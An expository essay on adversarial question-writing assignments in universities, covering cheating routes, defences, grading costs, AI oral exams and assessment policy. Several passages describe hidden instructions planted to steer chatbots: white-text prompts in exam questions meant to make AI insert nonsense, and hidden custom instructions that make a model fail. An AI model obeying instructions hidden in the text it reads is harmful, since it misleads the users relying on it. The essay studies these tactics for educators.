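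Deliberate gaps are the easiest to get around, because a stronger model can do the work. At Queens College, it could have written the explanation. At HES-SO, a student could have asked the altered model about every topic in the course and had a stronger one mark the answers, which would probably have exposed the gap quickly.

Finding a real failure in a leading model is harder, since there may be no stronger model to ask.

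### How well models write questions that other models fail

In *The Token Games* (2026), Henniger and Poesia had 18 models set puzzles for each other. Each puzzle is a short program that checks an answer. A very easy one might accept any whole number whose square ends in 444, such as 38. The model that writes a puzzle must also supply a solution, and it wins the round if that solution works and its opponent can't find one.

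The writers won only 16.3% of their rounds. Their opponents solved 55.6% of the puzzles, and in the remaining 28.2% the writer's own solution was wrong.

| Model | Rounds won as writer | Valid puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 69.5% |

The high rates at the top are partly due to weak opponents, such as GPT-4o, which solved only 20.8% of the valid puzzles it faced. Only 2.4% of valid puzzles beat GPT-5.5. At that rate, a student would need about 29 valid puzzles for an even chance of beating it, or about 40 attempts if 28% of them have wrong solutions. The tournament cost about $2,400 for 12,852 rounds, or 19 cents each, so 40 attempts would cost around $8, or somewhat more with an expensive model. A program could run them while the student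 did something else.

But many of the successful puzzles would be useless in a course. The strongest writers favoured codes and hashing, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A writer can choose an answer and then scramble it, without ever having to solve the puzzle itself. A teacher can rule this out by requiring questions to draw on knowledge from the course, such as ecology or economics.

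*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used more conventional mathematics problems, 39% of which were solved by every model that tried. Better prompting made the problems much harder. When the four models best at writing problems produced one from a single request, other models got it wrong 5.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 9.5% when the writing model first drafted its own instructions, and to 25% when it also revised the problem to make it harder. A student could copy this method with three prompts.

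Problems written by the two newest models defeated at least one of the three previous leading models 27.6% of the time, compared with 8% for problems written by the other participants. A teacher who keeps using last year's model therefore makes it easier for students to cheat this way.

*Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write mathematics questions that exactly one of two other models could solve. One had to succeed because an impossibly hard question would beat any model. The writing model could first try four questions on both solvers. The best writing model succeeded 44.9% of the time, and success was least common when both solvers were large models.

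A model that can solve a question is a poor guide to how hard classmates will find it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models tended to agree with each other about which questions were difficult, but not with students. An AI-written question may therefore be most likely to fail when classmates try to answer it.

### Whether a model can predict its own mistakes

A lazier student might ask a model what it gets wrong, but this doesn't work very well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would fail.

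Newer models still have this problem. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on two sets of computer tasks. The strongest, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-9B, by 38 and 41. On one task, Qwen estimated its chance of success at 88% and then failed all 32 attempts.

A model's account of its own weaknesses may also be generic. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they actually behaved, for example when a user pushed back. The correlation was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well (0.28). These tests covered conduct more than course knowledge, but a student who asks a chatbot for its weak points will probably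 get a list that would fit any chatbot.

Models are poor at predicting which questions they will get wrong, but students can still cheat by testing the questions to find out. Having a different model write the questions may also help. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), eight models wrote questions about indirect and playful Chinese online comments. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 89.82% of its own questions correctly but only 59.70% of those by other models. Some of this gap may come from bad questions, since several models scored below 50% on questions by Llama, which isn't an especially strong model. The best solver also isn't always the best writer. In *League of LLMs* (2025), o3-mini did well on other models' programming questions but wrote some of the easiest ones.

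### Keys, explanations and records

AI can write an answer key in seconds, but the key may be wrong. In Henniger and Poesia's tournament, an average of 28.2% of solutions were faulty, and Gemini 3 Flash got 51.2% of its own puzzles wrong. Running a puzzle's program exposes the mistake. Most course questions can't be checked this way, and a student who didn't write the question will find it hard to notice that its key is wrong.

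The explanation is easier to fake, because a good explanation and a merely fluent one can look alike. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a small study in which six models tried to identify which of several answers a teenager had written. The model that gave the most detailed diagnosis of its own mistake was also the least accurate and most confident when it judged the answers blind. A marker therefore can't treat a specific, technical account of an error as evidence that the account is right.

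The tests in the marking scheme are a better safeguard against false explanations, but an AI agent could run every test in the rent example and write up the results accurately. The student could then submit the write-up as their own work.

A less careful student could have a model invent the record, with a dozen dated versions of a question, plausible wrong answers and a reason for each revision. A marker who reads the record closely might find a contradiction, but shouldn't count on finding one.

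### Faking or borrowing a failure

Students can also cheat without having AI write anything. A student who finds a question that works can pass it to friends. Another can search for an old model's failure and present it as current, or crop the model's name out of the screenshot.

Students can also steer the model into a wrong answer. A student might tell it early in the conversation that every vessel in this course is rigid, then ask about the argon and submit only the last exchange. Many chatbots let users save instructions that apply to every conversation but don't appear in the transcript. HES-SO's teachers created their gap with a short hidden instruction, and a student can use one to make a chatbot fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

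Altering the evidence is even easier. A web browser lets users edit the text of a page on their screen, so a student can change "towards nitrogen and hydrogen" to "nothing changes" and take an ordinary screenshot.

### Defences and what they leave open

| Way to cheat | Main defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the question | Writing in class, on a topic announced at the start | Students can memorise an adaptable question |
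| AI writes the key or explanation | Short oral defence | Students can study the AI's work beforehand |
| AI invents the record | Logs from the university's own platform | Students can paste in attempts that AI wrote |
| Students share a known failure | Credit only for the first finder | Rewording, and unfairness to independent finders |
| A student uses an outdated model | Teacher reruns the question on a fixed model | A newer model can help to beat the fixed one |
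| A student steers the model or edits a screenshot | Teacher reruns the question in a new conversation | Some honest failures won't recur |

Rerunning the question is the most useful of these defences because it makes screenshots almost irrelevant. The teacher has to choose how many wrong answers to require. Suppose the model gets an honest student's question wrong 60% of the time and a forged question wrong only 5% of the time. If the teacher runs each question five times and accepts those the model gets wrong at least twice, 91% of the honest questions pass and 2% of the forged ones do. Requiring three wrong answers would reject about a third of the honest questions.

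The reruns must use the same model and settings that the students had. Yang and colleagues' Socrates gives every student the same environment, which students can't modify, and saves their answers for the grader. But an outside developer may change or withdraw its model during the term. A university can avoid this by running an open model itself, but that model will probably be weaker than the leading ones and therefore easier to beat with AI-written questions.

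The platform's logs show when each attempt was made and what the student typed. Instructors can use them to catch a made-up record of attempts, but a student can still copy questions from another model open on a second screen. A polished question with no earlier drafts is a reason to talk to the student, but it doesn't prove cheating, since some people draft on paper.

Kucharavy and colleagues tried to discourage sharing by announcing that if several students reported the same failure with the same prompts, only the first would get the bonus. They also didn't tell students before the midterm whether their submissions had succeeded, so students who wanted to share a failure couldn't be sure it was valid. Only five students succeeded, so there was little opportunity to see whether the rule worked. Students could get around it by rewording the prompts, and a strict version would punish those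 who found the same gap independently. This is especially likely when the teacher has planted only one gap. A fairer rule might give full marks to students who found the gap independently and can show how they searched.

Basing the assignment on course-specific material is less of a safeguard than it used to be, because students can upload the material to an AI. Grari and colleagues' system could work from lecture notes as easily as from contracts. Using a larger collection of material doesn't prevent this either. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) describes an automatic search, within a fixed budget, for the passages on which a model makes the most errors. Material that exists only in students' memories is safer, but an assignment based on it may mostly test attendance.

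Writing in class gives better protection if the teacher announces the topic at the start and students can reach only the fixed model. The teacher also has to stop students from asking that model to write the question, and the logs help with this. But finding a good question may take many failed attempts, and a student will get through fewer of them in 90 minutes than in a week.

A short oral defence can follow work done at home. For the rent question, an examiner could ask how many flats tenants would rent if the cap were $1,400. The new rent of $1,350 would then be below the cap, so the answer is 950. The examiner could also ask what would happen if the university brought demand for only 100 more flats instead of 300. The rent would be $1,250, the original $1,300 cap would have no effect, and tenants would rent 850 flats. A student who understands the question can work this out in a minute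 or two, but one who copied it from a chatbot may not know where to start.

The defence can't show who wrote the question. A student could have AI do the whole assignment, study the result for an evening and answer questions about it well. The student would have learned some economics, but not how to find a model's mistakes.

### The NYU oral exams

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an undergraduate course on managing AI products in which students had been handing in good written analyses. When the teachers questioned them in class, many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work. The teachers didn't ban AI in response. "We encourage people to use AI," Ipeirotis told Washington Square News (2026), the student newspaper. Because oral exams are expensive, the two researchers, at New York University's Stern School of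 Business, tried to reduce the cost by having AI conduct them.

The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. They took the final exam from home, at any time during a nine-day period, and recorded themselves on a webcam. One voice agent checked the student's identity, a second asked about the student's project, and a third discussed a case from the course. The exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the first term and 30 in the second. The agents based follow-up questions on the student's answers and, according to Fortune (2026), gave clues to students who struggled.

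Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then graded the transcript on five criteria, each worth up to four points. Each model read the others' scores and reasons and revised its own, and then Claude produced the final grade. In the first term, all three gave the same score 29% of the time before this exchange and 74% afterwards. In the second term, agreement rose from 49% to 86%.

Agreement between models doesn't show that the grades are right. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 exams from the first term, and the instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, which were the most lenient. The instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the evidence behind them. This only weakly confirms those scores, because the models' arguments may have been persuasive but wrong. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they still need a comparison with experts who grade blind.

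Grading cost 29 cents per exam in the first term and an estimated 96 cents in the second, mainly because the second term used a more expensive model for the final grade. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice agent. A university that exceeds the subscription's limit would pay about $3.40 for a 30-minute exam. For comparison, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders, each spending 25 minutes per student at $25 an hour, would cost $750 for a class of 36. Ipeirotis and Rizakos spent four to eight hours writing the questions and grading criteria for a new exam.

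In the first term, the agent asked two or more questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns. It spoke in a professor's cloned voice, which students found aggressive, and one asked the team to "make it less mean." It was also told to choose randomly among eight cases but picked the same one in six of the first seven exams, so early students could have warned later ones. For the second term, the researchers added a program that caught turns with multiple questions, which reduced them to 11%. They also changed the voice and had ordinary code choose the case.

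| Students' views | Autumn 2025 (30 replies) | Spring 2026 (32 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam tested actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| More stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Would prefer a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Would prefer an oral exam with a person | 27% | 19% |
| Would prefer an oral exam with AI | 13% | 25% |

The fixes may explain why the second group was happier, but the groups were made up of different students and several things changed at once. Most still found the exam more stressful than a written one. Some international students had trouble expressing what they knew quickly in English, which is a serious drawback for a test of economics or chemistry. But some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams.

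Students could also cheat during the exam by having a second AI feed them answers through a headset, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos know of no way to prevent this completely. The webcam recording discourages help from another person in the room, but that person could stay out of view. Ipeirotis and Rizakos worry less about rehearsal, because a student who can answer unpredictable follow-up questions has learned the material. Meeting the student in person would prevent most live help during a five-minute defence of one adversarial question.

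### Staff time for a class of 100

Suppose each of 100 students submits one question with an answer key, an explanation and a record of attempts. Three classmates answer each question without seeing the key. The times below are guesses that a teacher should replace with their own.

| Task | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Writing the instructions, testing the fixed model and setting up automatic reruns | 8 |
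| Disputed reruns | 20 questions, 6 minutes each | 2 |
| Doubtful keys | 30 questions, 15 minutes each | 7.5 |
| Marking | 100 submissions, 12 minutes each | 20 |
| Oral defence | 100 students, 5 minutes each plus 3 for notes and changeover | 13.3 |
| **Total** | | **50.8** |

That is about half an hour per student. Marking the written work takes longer than the oral defence, and the marking time is the least certain figure. If marking took 20 minutes per submission, the total would rise to about 64 hours. The classmates' blind answers would take another 50 hours of student time, at ten minutes per answer.

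A teacher could save nearly nine hours by examining only a random third of the class, as long as students don't know in advance who will be chosen. A student who had AI do the work would then have a two-in-three chance of avoiding the defence, so the teacher should also call in anyone whose logs or reruns look odd.

Recorded answers are another option. Ivey Business School's *The Exam Problem* (2026) describes an exam in which all students record short video responses at the same time, so they can't pass the questions on. Watching 100 five-minute videos would take 8.3 hours instead of 13.3, but nobody could ask follow-up questions.

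An AI examiner would save less than the NYU figures suggest. At 11 cents a minute, 100 five-minute defences would cost about $55. Setting up the exam might take six hours, the middle of the NYU range. The NYU rule flagged about 3% of exams in the second term for disagreement between the grading models, so a person might spend another hour reviewing three of them. The first-year total would be seven hours, compared with 13.3 for human examiners. The saving would be much larger in a class of 1,000, where the same defences would take human examiners 133 hours.

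## What a mark for this work can certify

Suppose a student's question survives the reruns, classmates can answer it, the oral defence goes well, and the student gets 17 out of 20. Whether that mark is useful to an employer or the teacher of the next course depends on its validity and security. A mark is valid if it measures what the university claims, and secure if the work is the student's own.

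A mark that isn't secure is usually not valid either, because a chatbot's answers about genetics don't show what the student knows. But a secure mark can still be invalid. If a teacher supervises a genetics exam closely and then grades only the handwriting, nobody can cheat, but the marks don't measure knowledge of genetics.

The validity of a mark also depends on what it is used to claim. UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* criticises sorting assessments into good and bad, and credits the measurement theorists Messick and Kane with the idea that validity rests on how people interpret a result. A high mark for one adversarial question about chemical equilibrium may be sound evidence that a student understands that topic, but it is poor evidence that they understand first-year chemistry as a whole, because students choose their own topics and can avoid the ones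 they find hard.

### Two abilities in one mark

The exercise requires knowledge of the subject and skill at testing a model, and a student can have one without the other. In an invented genetics course, Ana writes this question:

> Each of a man's parents carries exactly one copy of a gene variant. People with two copies always develop a disease, but never before age 40. People with one copy or none never develop it. The man is 25 and healthy. What is the chance that he carries exactly one copy?

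The answer is 1/2. The model answers 2/3, which would be right if the disease appeared at birth, because the man's good health would then rule out two copies. At 25, his good health doesn't rule out anything. Ana explains all of this well, but she asks the model only once, asserts that it "memorised the textbook", and corrects it by telling it the answer.

Ben takes a textbook problem in which the disease does appear at birth. He copies the answer, 2/3, from the back of the book but can't explain why it isn't 1/2. He adds irrelevant family history until the model fails. Then he runs the original and padded versions ten times each, changes one detail at a time, and finds a small hint that helps the model where an irrelevant one doesn't.

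The marking scheme described earlier gives them the same total:

| Part | Points available | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Key | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Model's reasoning | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cause | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Correction | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **13** | **13** |

Ana would probably do well in a supervised genetics exam, and Ben would probably do badly. Ben would be more useful to a company testing a medical chatbot, at least while someone else supplied the right answers. No one could tell from a mark of 13 which of the two had earned it.

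The teacher can fix this by reporting one mark for the first three parts, which mostly depend on genetics, and another for the last two, which mostly depend on testing. Ana then has 13 out of 13 for genetics and 0 out of 7 for testing, while Ben has 6 out of 13 and 7 out of 7. A genetics teacher who hasn't taught students how to test a model should probably count only the genetics mark.

### Detecting AI use

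For almost every assignment, it has become harder to establish whether the work is the student's own. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a polling company's December 2025 survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and 53% the year before that. The most common use was getting an explanation of a concept (61%). A quarter had edited AI-written text and put it into their work, and 12% had included such text directly, compared with 3% two years earlier. These are students' own reports, so the figures for putting AI-written text into their work may be too low.

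The most obvious response is software meant to recognise AI-written text. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) consider detecting it with certainty "all but impossible" in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, their guidance for Australia's higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA). This is an expert judgement, given without error rates. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* adds that detection is unfair, because students who have the newest tools or know how to alter the output can evade it more easily.

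Even a fairly accurate detector would accuse many innocent students. Suppose 120 of 1,000 essays contain pasted AI text, and a detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest. It would flag 96 essays correctly and about 18 wrongly, so roughly one accusation in six would be false. An honest student who submits 30 essays during a degree would have a 45% chance of at least one false accusation. These rates are invented, but students do worry about being accused. In the UK survey, 42% gave the risk of an accusation as a reason to use AI less, and one student wrote that they worried constantly even though they had never used AI to write an assignment.

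AI-text detection is particularly poorly suited to adversarial question writing, because every submission has to include a model's answers. Detectors also check for AI wording, but the valuable part of a question is its idea. A student can get the 40-year-old threshold from a chatbot and still write the question in their own words.

### Questions meant to resist AI

Some teachers try to write exam questions that AI can't answer, which makes the teacher the adversarial author. The University of Louisville's *Test Question Design to Disrupt Generative AI Misuse* recommends unfamiliar scenarios, subtle reasoning errors, competing constraints, custom diagrams and questions about exceptions. For example, a teacher could replace a question about the ethics of moving a factory with one about an invented brewery, River City Ales, that wants to bottle its beer in Southern Indiana but has to respect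 union agreements from Lecture 4.

Louisville reasons that unusual material should make models fail because they predict likely words from patterns in their training data. It reports no tests of this, and the evidence from 2026 is against it, since leading models learned invented number languages and did almost perfectly on engineering assignments, often from screenshots. A student can also upload the notes from Lecture 4. The diagrams prevent quick copying and pasting, but taking a screenshot is hardly more work.

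The EPFL results suggested that making questions harder can also hurt honest students. A few students in the UK survey complained that their university had made assessments harder because of AI.

Adversarial question writing has an advantage over advice of this kind because somebody tries the question on a model. A teacher could collect a class's best questions, with their checked answer keys, and use versions of them in a later supervised exam. The questions in that exam would need to test the subject well but wouldn't need to defeat AI.

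### The Alcorn State midterm

Hidden-text traps are meant to catch students who paste a question into a chatbot. In the summer of 2026, Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, set an online question about the Industrial Revolution for a midterm. He added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI to mention Madagascar in a way that made no sense.

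According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), 32 of the 35 students in two classes submitted answers containing such material. One essay included the sentence "Madagascar floats sideways through the afternoon." Gibson failed all 32 on that part of the midterm and invited them to contest the grade, which two of them did.

A sentence like that is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because nobody writes it by accident. It also suggests that the students hadn't read what they submitted. But the account comes from Gibson's own videos, and two summer classes are too few to show how common this is. The UK survey's 12% is much lower, though its students were reporting their own behaviour. The other three Alcorn students may have done their own work, or they may have typed out the question, used a screenshot or deleted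 the odd sentences.

Innocent students can also fall into a trap. A blind student's screen reader may read white text aloud as if it were part of the question. A student who pastes the question into a chatbot just to translate it may get the hidden instruction back in the translation. TechSpot doesn't report that either happened at Alcorn State, but a teacher who sets a trap should plan for both.

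In *Experimenting With Hidden Prompts on Exams*, on The Renegade Coder, computing lecturer Jeremy Grifski describes trying a less conspicuous version and then giving it up. He added tiny transparent text to a take-home exam that could mislead a model, such as an extra line of code that changed a variable. He coded the text so that screen readers would skip it, and warned students that some questions contained it. The same students repeatedly chose the impossible answers it led to.

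The median on this exam fell from 87% to 81.5%. Grifski had also started drawing questions from a larger bank, and he doubted that cheating explained the whole drop. He removed the hidden text mainly to protect innocent students. A student who copied the code into an editor to run it, which he considered a good use of resources, would also copy the hidden line and get a wrong answer. He was especially concerned about students with disabilities.

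A trap also does little to make an assessment valid. Gibson had good evidence that 32 students hadn't written their own answers, but he still didn't know what they understood about the Industrial Revolution. In adversarial question writing, a trap in the assignment material would catch students doing what the teacher asked, since pasting text into a chatbot is part of the task.

### Supervised exams

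Supervision does provide evidence of what a student can do alone. At the University of Sydney, it must be in person, and staff must be able to restrict phones and wearables such as smart glasses, rings and earpieces. But it covers far from all of the university's assessment. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* reports that in 2024 students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions, while the university ran about 1,900 exams with more than 220,000 individual sittings and 460 tests during term with more than 67,000 sittings.

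The university describes securing assessments as expensive, inconvenient and intrusive, and expects the work to grow as AI spreads into everyday devices. Lodge and colleagues worry that teachers will fall back on timed exams because these are familiar. They expect this to reduce the variety of assessment and deepen existing inequities.

Timed exams also measure only what students can do in the time allowed. Ana could show in ten minutes that she understands inheritance, but Ben's 20 runs and his search for a hint would be hard to fit into a two-hour paper. An exam can't test that skill unless students have access to a model. But Sydney lets examiners allow AI in supervised assessments, so students could work with a fixed model in a computer room with staff present.

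### Changing the rules or changing the task

In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue that most universities have responded to AI by changing the instructions for assessments but not the tasks themselves. They call such changes discursive, because they work only if students understand the rules and choose to follow them. A common example is the traffic light system, in which red means no AI, amber some and green any. Cameras and police help enforce real traffic lights, but universities have no comparable way to enforce a red label on an essay. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion".

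A structural change alters the task so that it works without relying on students to obey rules. Academica's *Assessment must be redesigned, not just regulated, in the age of AI* gives two examples: writing in class and reflecting aloud on how they produced the work.

AI can write the question, the key, the explanation and the record in an adversarial question writing assignment. Telling students to write these themselves is therefore a discursive change, even if the assignment is original and looks like a structural one. Rerunning the question is a structural change, but it confirms only that the model fails. The oral defence, or writing under supervision, connects the work to the student.

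The same test rules out some popular alternatives. Duke Kunshan University's teaching centre lists planning documents, annotated drafts and reflective commentaries as examples of structural changes, but AI can produce all three. The centre also lists oral explanations, which are harder to fake.

In *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, Carrigan (2026) considers the argument overstated. He points out that many students want to learn and follow the rules, that clear expectations help them do both, and that clear rules let universities handle misconduct more precisely. Having run a large postgraduate programme, he doubts that universities can assess students' working process reliably except in small classes with plenty of staff.

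He is right that rules have uses, and an adversarial assignment still needs to specify what help is acceptable. But if most students obey the rules and a few don't, the teacher can't tell which marks to believe.

### Where the exercise fits in Australian policy

The University of Sydney divides all assessment into two lanes. Secured assessments are supervised in person and establish what students have learned. Open assessments don't have that supervision, and their main purpose is to help students learn. The university doesn't let teachers ban or restrict AI in open assessments, because it believes unenforceable bans damage validity.

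Adversarial question writing at home would be an open assessment. A Sydney teacher could name the model students have to defeat, since that defines the problem, but couldn't forbid them from getting help from another model. needednowlt's *What are we going to do about marking now?* asks whether marks for open work go to the student or to the AI, and a teacher marking these questions often couldn't tell which.

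Sydney's framework lets a teacher pair an open task, such as a presentation made with AI, with a separate secured session of live questions about it. This would suit the exercise well, because the student could write the adversarial question at home with any help they like, then answer questions about it in person. Any claim about what the student knows would be based on the in-person session.

TEQSA's guidance leads to much the same place. Lodge and colleagues give universities three options for each assessment:

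- allow AI within set limits, knowing that students can then usually have it do the whole task
- design a task in which using AI makes no difference to whether students demonstrate the learning
- supervise students directly

Models can write questions that defeat other models, which weakens the case for the second option in adversarial question writing. The exercise belongs under the first option when students do it at home, and the live questions belong under the third.

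How much the live questions matter depends on the rest of the degree. Some universities plan to secure at least one task in every course, which students must complete satisfactorily to pass. Five minutes on one question is too narrow to serve as that task, unless the examiner also asks about other topics. Other universities secure fewer, larger assessments across a whole degree. An adversarial assignment at one of these universities could omit the defence, because a later supervised assessment would cover the same knowledge.

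The guidance isn't binding, and TEQSA commissioned it to support universities' own decisions. The legal standard behind the guidance requires students to demonstrate the learning outcomes of their course, and universities can meet the standard in different ways.

### Judging AI output

Some educators think this concern with security misses the point, because graduates will have AI at work and will need to know when it is wrong. Times Higher Education's *GenAI has not broken assessment it has exposed it* describes the issue as evaluative judgement, the ability to assess the quality of one's own or someone else's work. According to Academica's *Postsecondary institutions should focus on redrawing assessments rather than AI-related cheating*, Phillip Dawson, one of the researchers behind *Talk is cheap*, has declared that "the times of assessing what people know are gone."

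On this view, adversarial question writing is close to an ideal assessment. Students have to find where a model fails, prove it and explain how to fix it, and a student who does that with another model's help is working much as a professional would.

People need knowledge to judge an answer. Ben knew that the model was wrong only because the textbook gave the answer. With a new patient and no textbook, he couldn't have known whether 1/2 or 2/3 was right. Lodge, de Barba and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future*, want universities to teach evaluative judgement, but they base it on deep knowledge of a discipline. They also want secure assessment to continue for now, and warn against treating a record of how a student worked with AI as sufficient evidence by default.

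Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study of medical students that supports this. The students diagnosed virtual patients with or without an AI tool, and with or without feedback. Those who had the tool and feedback from lecturers did best, while those who had only the tool scored lowest and were the most confident. The description doesn't include the number of students or the size of the differences, so the study is only a warning against expecting judgement to develop from using AI.

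Universities can test judgement securely by giving students a model's answer in a supervised room and asking whether it is right, as the power engineering teachers at Georgia Tech did with ChatGPT's flawed solution. Everyone judges the same answer, and nobody has to find a question the model gets wrong. This is a better way to certify that a student can catch AI's mistakes than adversarial question writing, which is better for practice because the student also has to decide where to look.

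### Who has a harder time

Access to better AI can be a disadvantage in this assessment, although it usually helps students. If students test their questions on whatever model they have, those with free accounts may have a weaker model to beat than those who pay. Giving everyone the same target model removes that difference, but students with paid accounts can still use a stronger model to write their questions.

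The UK survey found that 59% of students from better-off households had used AI to generate text that academic year, compared with 51% of other students. Cost may not explain this, since free tools exist. The share of students who reported that their university provides AI tools rose from 9% to 38% in two years, and iTnews' *UNSW reveals new measures to deal with AI cheating* reports that UNSW is expanding ChatGPT Edu to 80,000 students, staff and researchers. A university licence reduces the gap, although a student can still buy a better tool.

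An update in the middle of term can be worse than unequal accounts. In the earlier example, a question the model got wrong 60% of the time had a 91% chance of passing the reruns. If an update cuts that error rate to 10%, the chance falls to 8%, even though the student has done nothing differently. Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* argues that a university should reconsider an AI system's approval when an update changes how students are assessed. For this exercise, the simplest precaution is to keep one version of the model for the whole term. If that isn't possible, the teacher should accept failures that the platform logged before the update.

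Models also fail much less often in some subjects than in others. If a model fails one question in four in histology and one in 50 in logic, and each question takes 20 minutes to write, the average search takes 80 minutes in histology and nearly 17 hours in logic, a difference that students on a mixed course would notice. In the humanities, many of the best questions have no single correct answer, and a weak essay on a novel isn't a wrong answer. Students there can't rely on finding wrong answers, even though only 25% of arts and humanities students in the UK survey thought AI content would get a good grade in their subject, compared with 42% of all students.

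Disabled students may face barriers at several stages. Using pictures in questions has been a good way to defeat models, but it favours sighted authors and shuts out blind classmates who have to answer the questions. A teacher can require a text description with every image, though the description may also help the model. A live defence is hard for some students who stammer or have severe anxiety. Supervised written answers to the same unexpected questions would test the same knowledge. A ban on devices can affect students who depend on them, and Sydney notes that manufacturers are already adding AI to hearing aids.

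The Mind File's *The off-ramp* objects more broadly that the two-lane approach will undo progress on inclusive education, because only the secured assessments will count as proof of learning. The exercise gives disabled students time and a choice of topic at home, but most of that benefit disappears if a five-minute conversation then decides the mark. Showing students the types of follow-up question in advance and giving anyone who struggles a second attempt would preserve more of it.

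### When to grade it

The exercise works as a graded component if everyone faces the same model, someone checks the answer keys, a well-documented failed attempt can earn full marks, and each student answers questions about the work in person. It should count for only a small part of the grade. In a course with ten topics, one question covers about a tenth of the material, so about 10% is reasonable. The exercise takes half an hour of staff time per student, as estimated earlier, which is a lot for 10% of the grade. A teacher with a large class may prefer to spend that time on something that covers more of the course.

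Making the exercise ungraded practice would cut the estimated time for a class of 100 from about 51 hours to 15.5, because there would be no marking, disputed reruns or defence. The remaining hours are for preparing the exercise and checking doubtful keys. Students could use any help they liked and would have no reason to forge screenshots. But few might take part, as happened at HES-SO even with bonus points. Giving a pass for any serious attempt, as Sydney suggests for some open work, may be a good compromise.

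Some courses should do neither. Beginners who can't yet tell a right answer from a fluent wrong one will learn more from ordinary problems, or from judging answers the teacher has already checked. The exercise also makes little sense where nobody has time to check the answer keys, because students could finish it more confident in a mistake than when they began.
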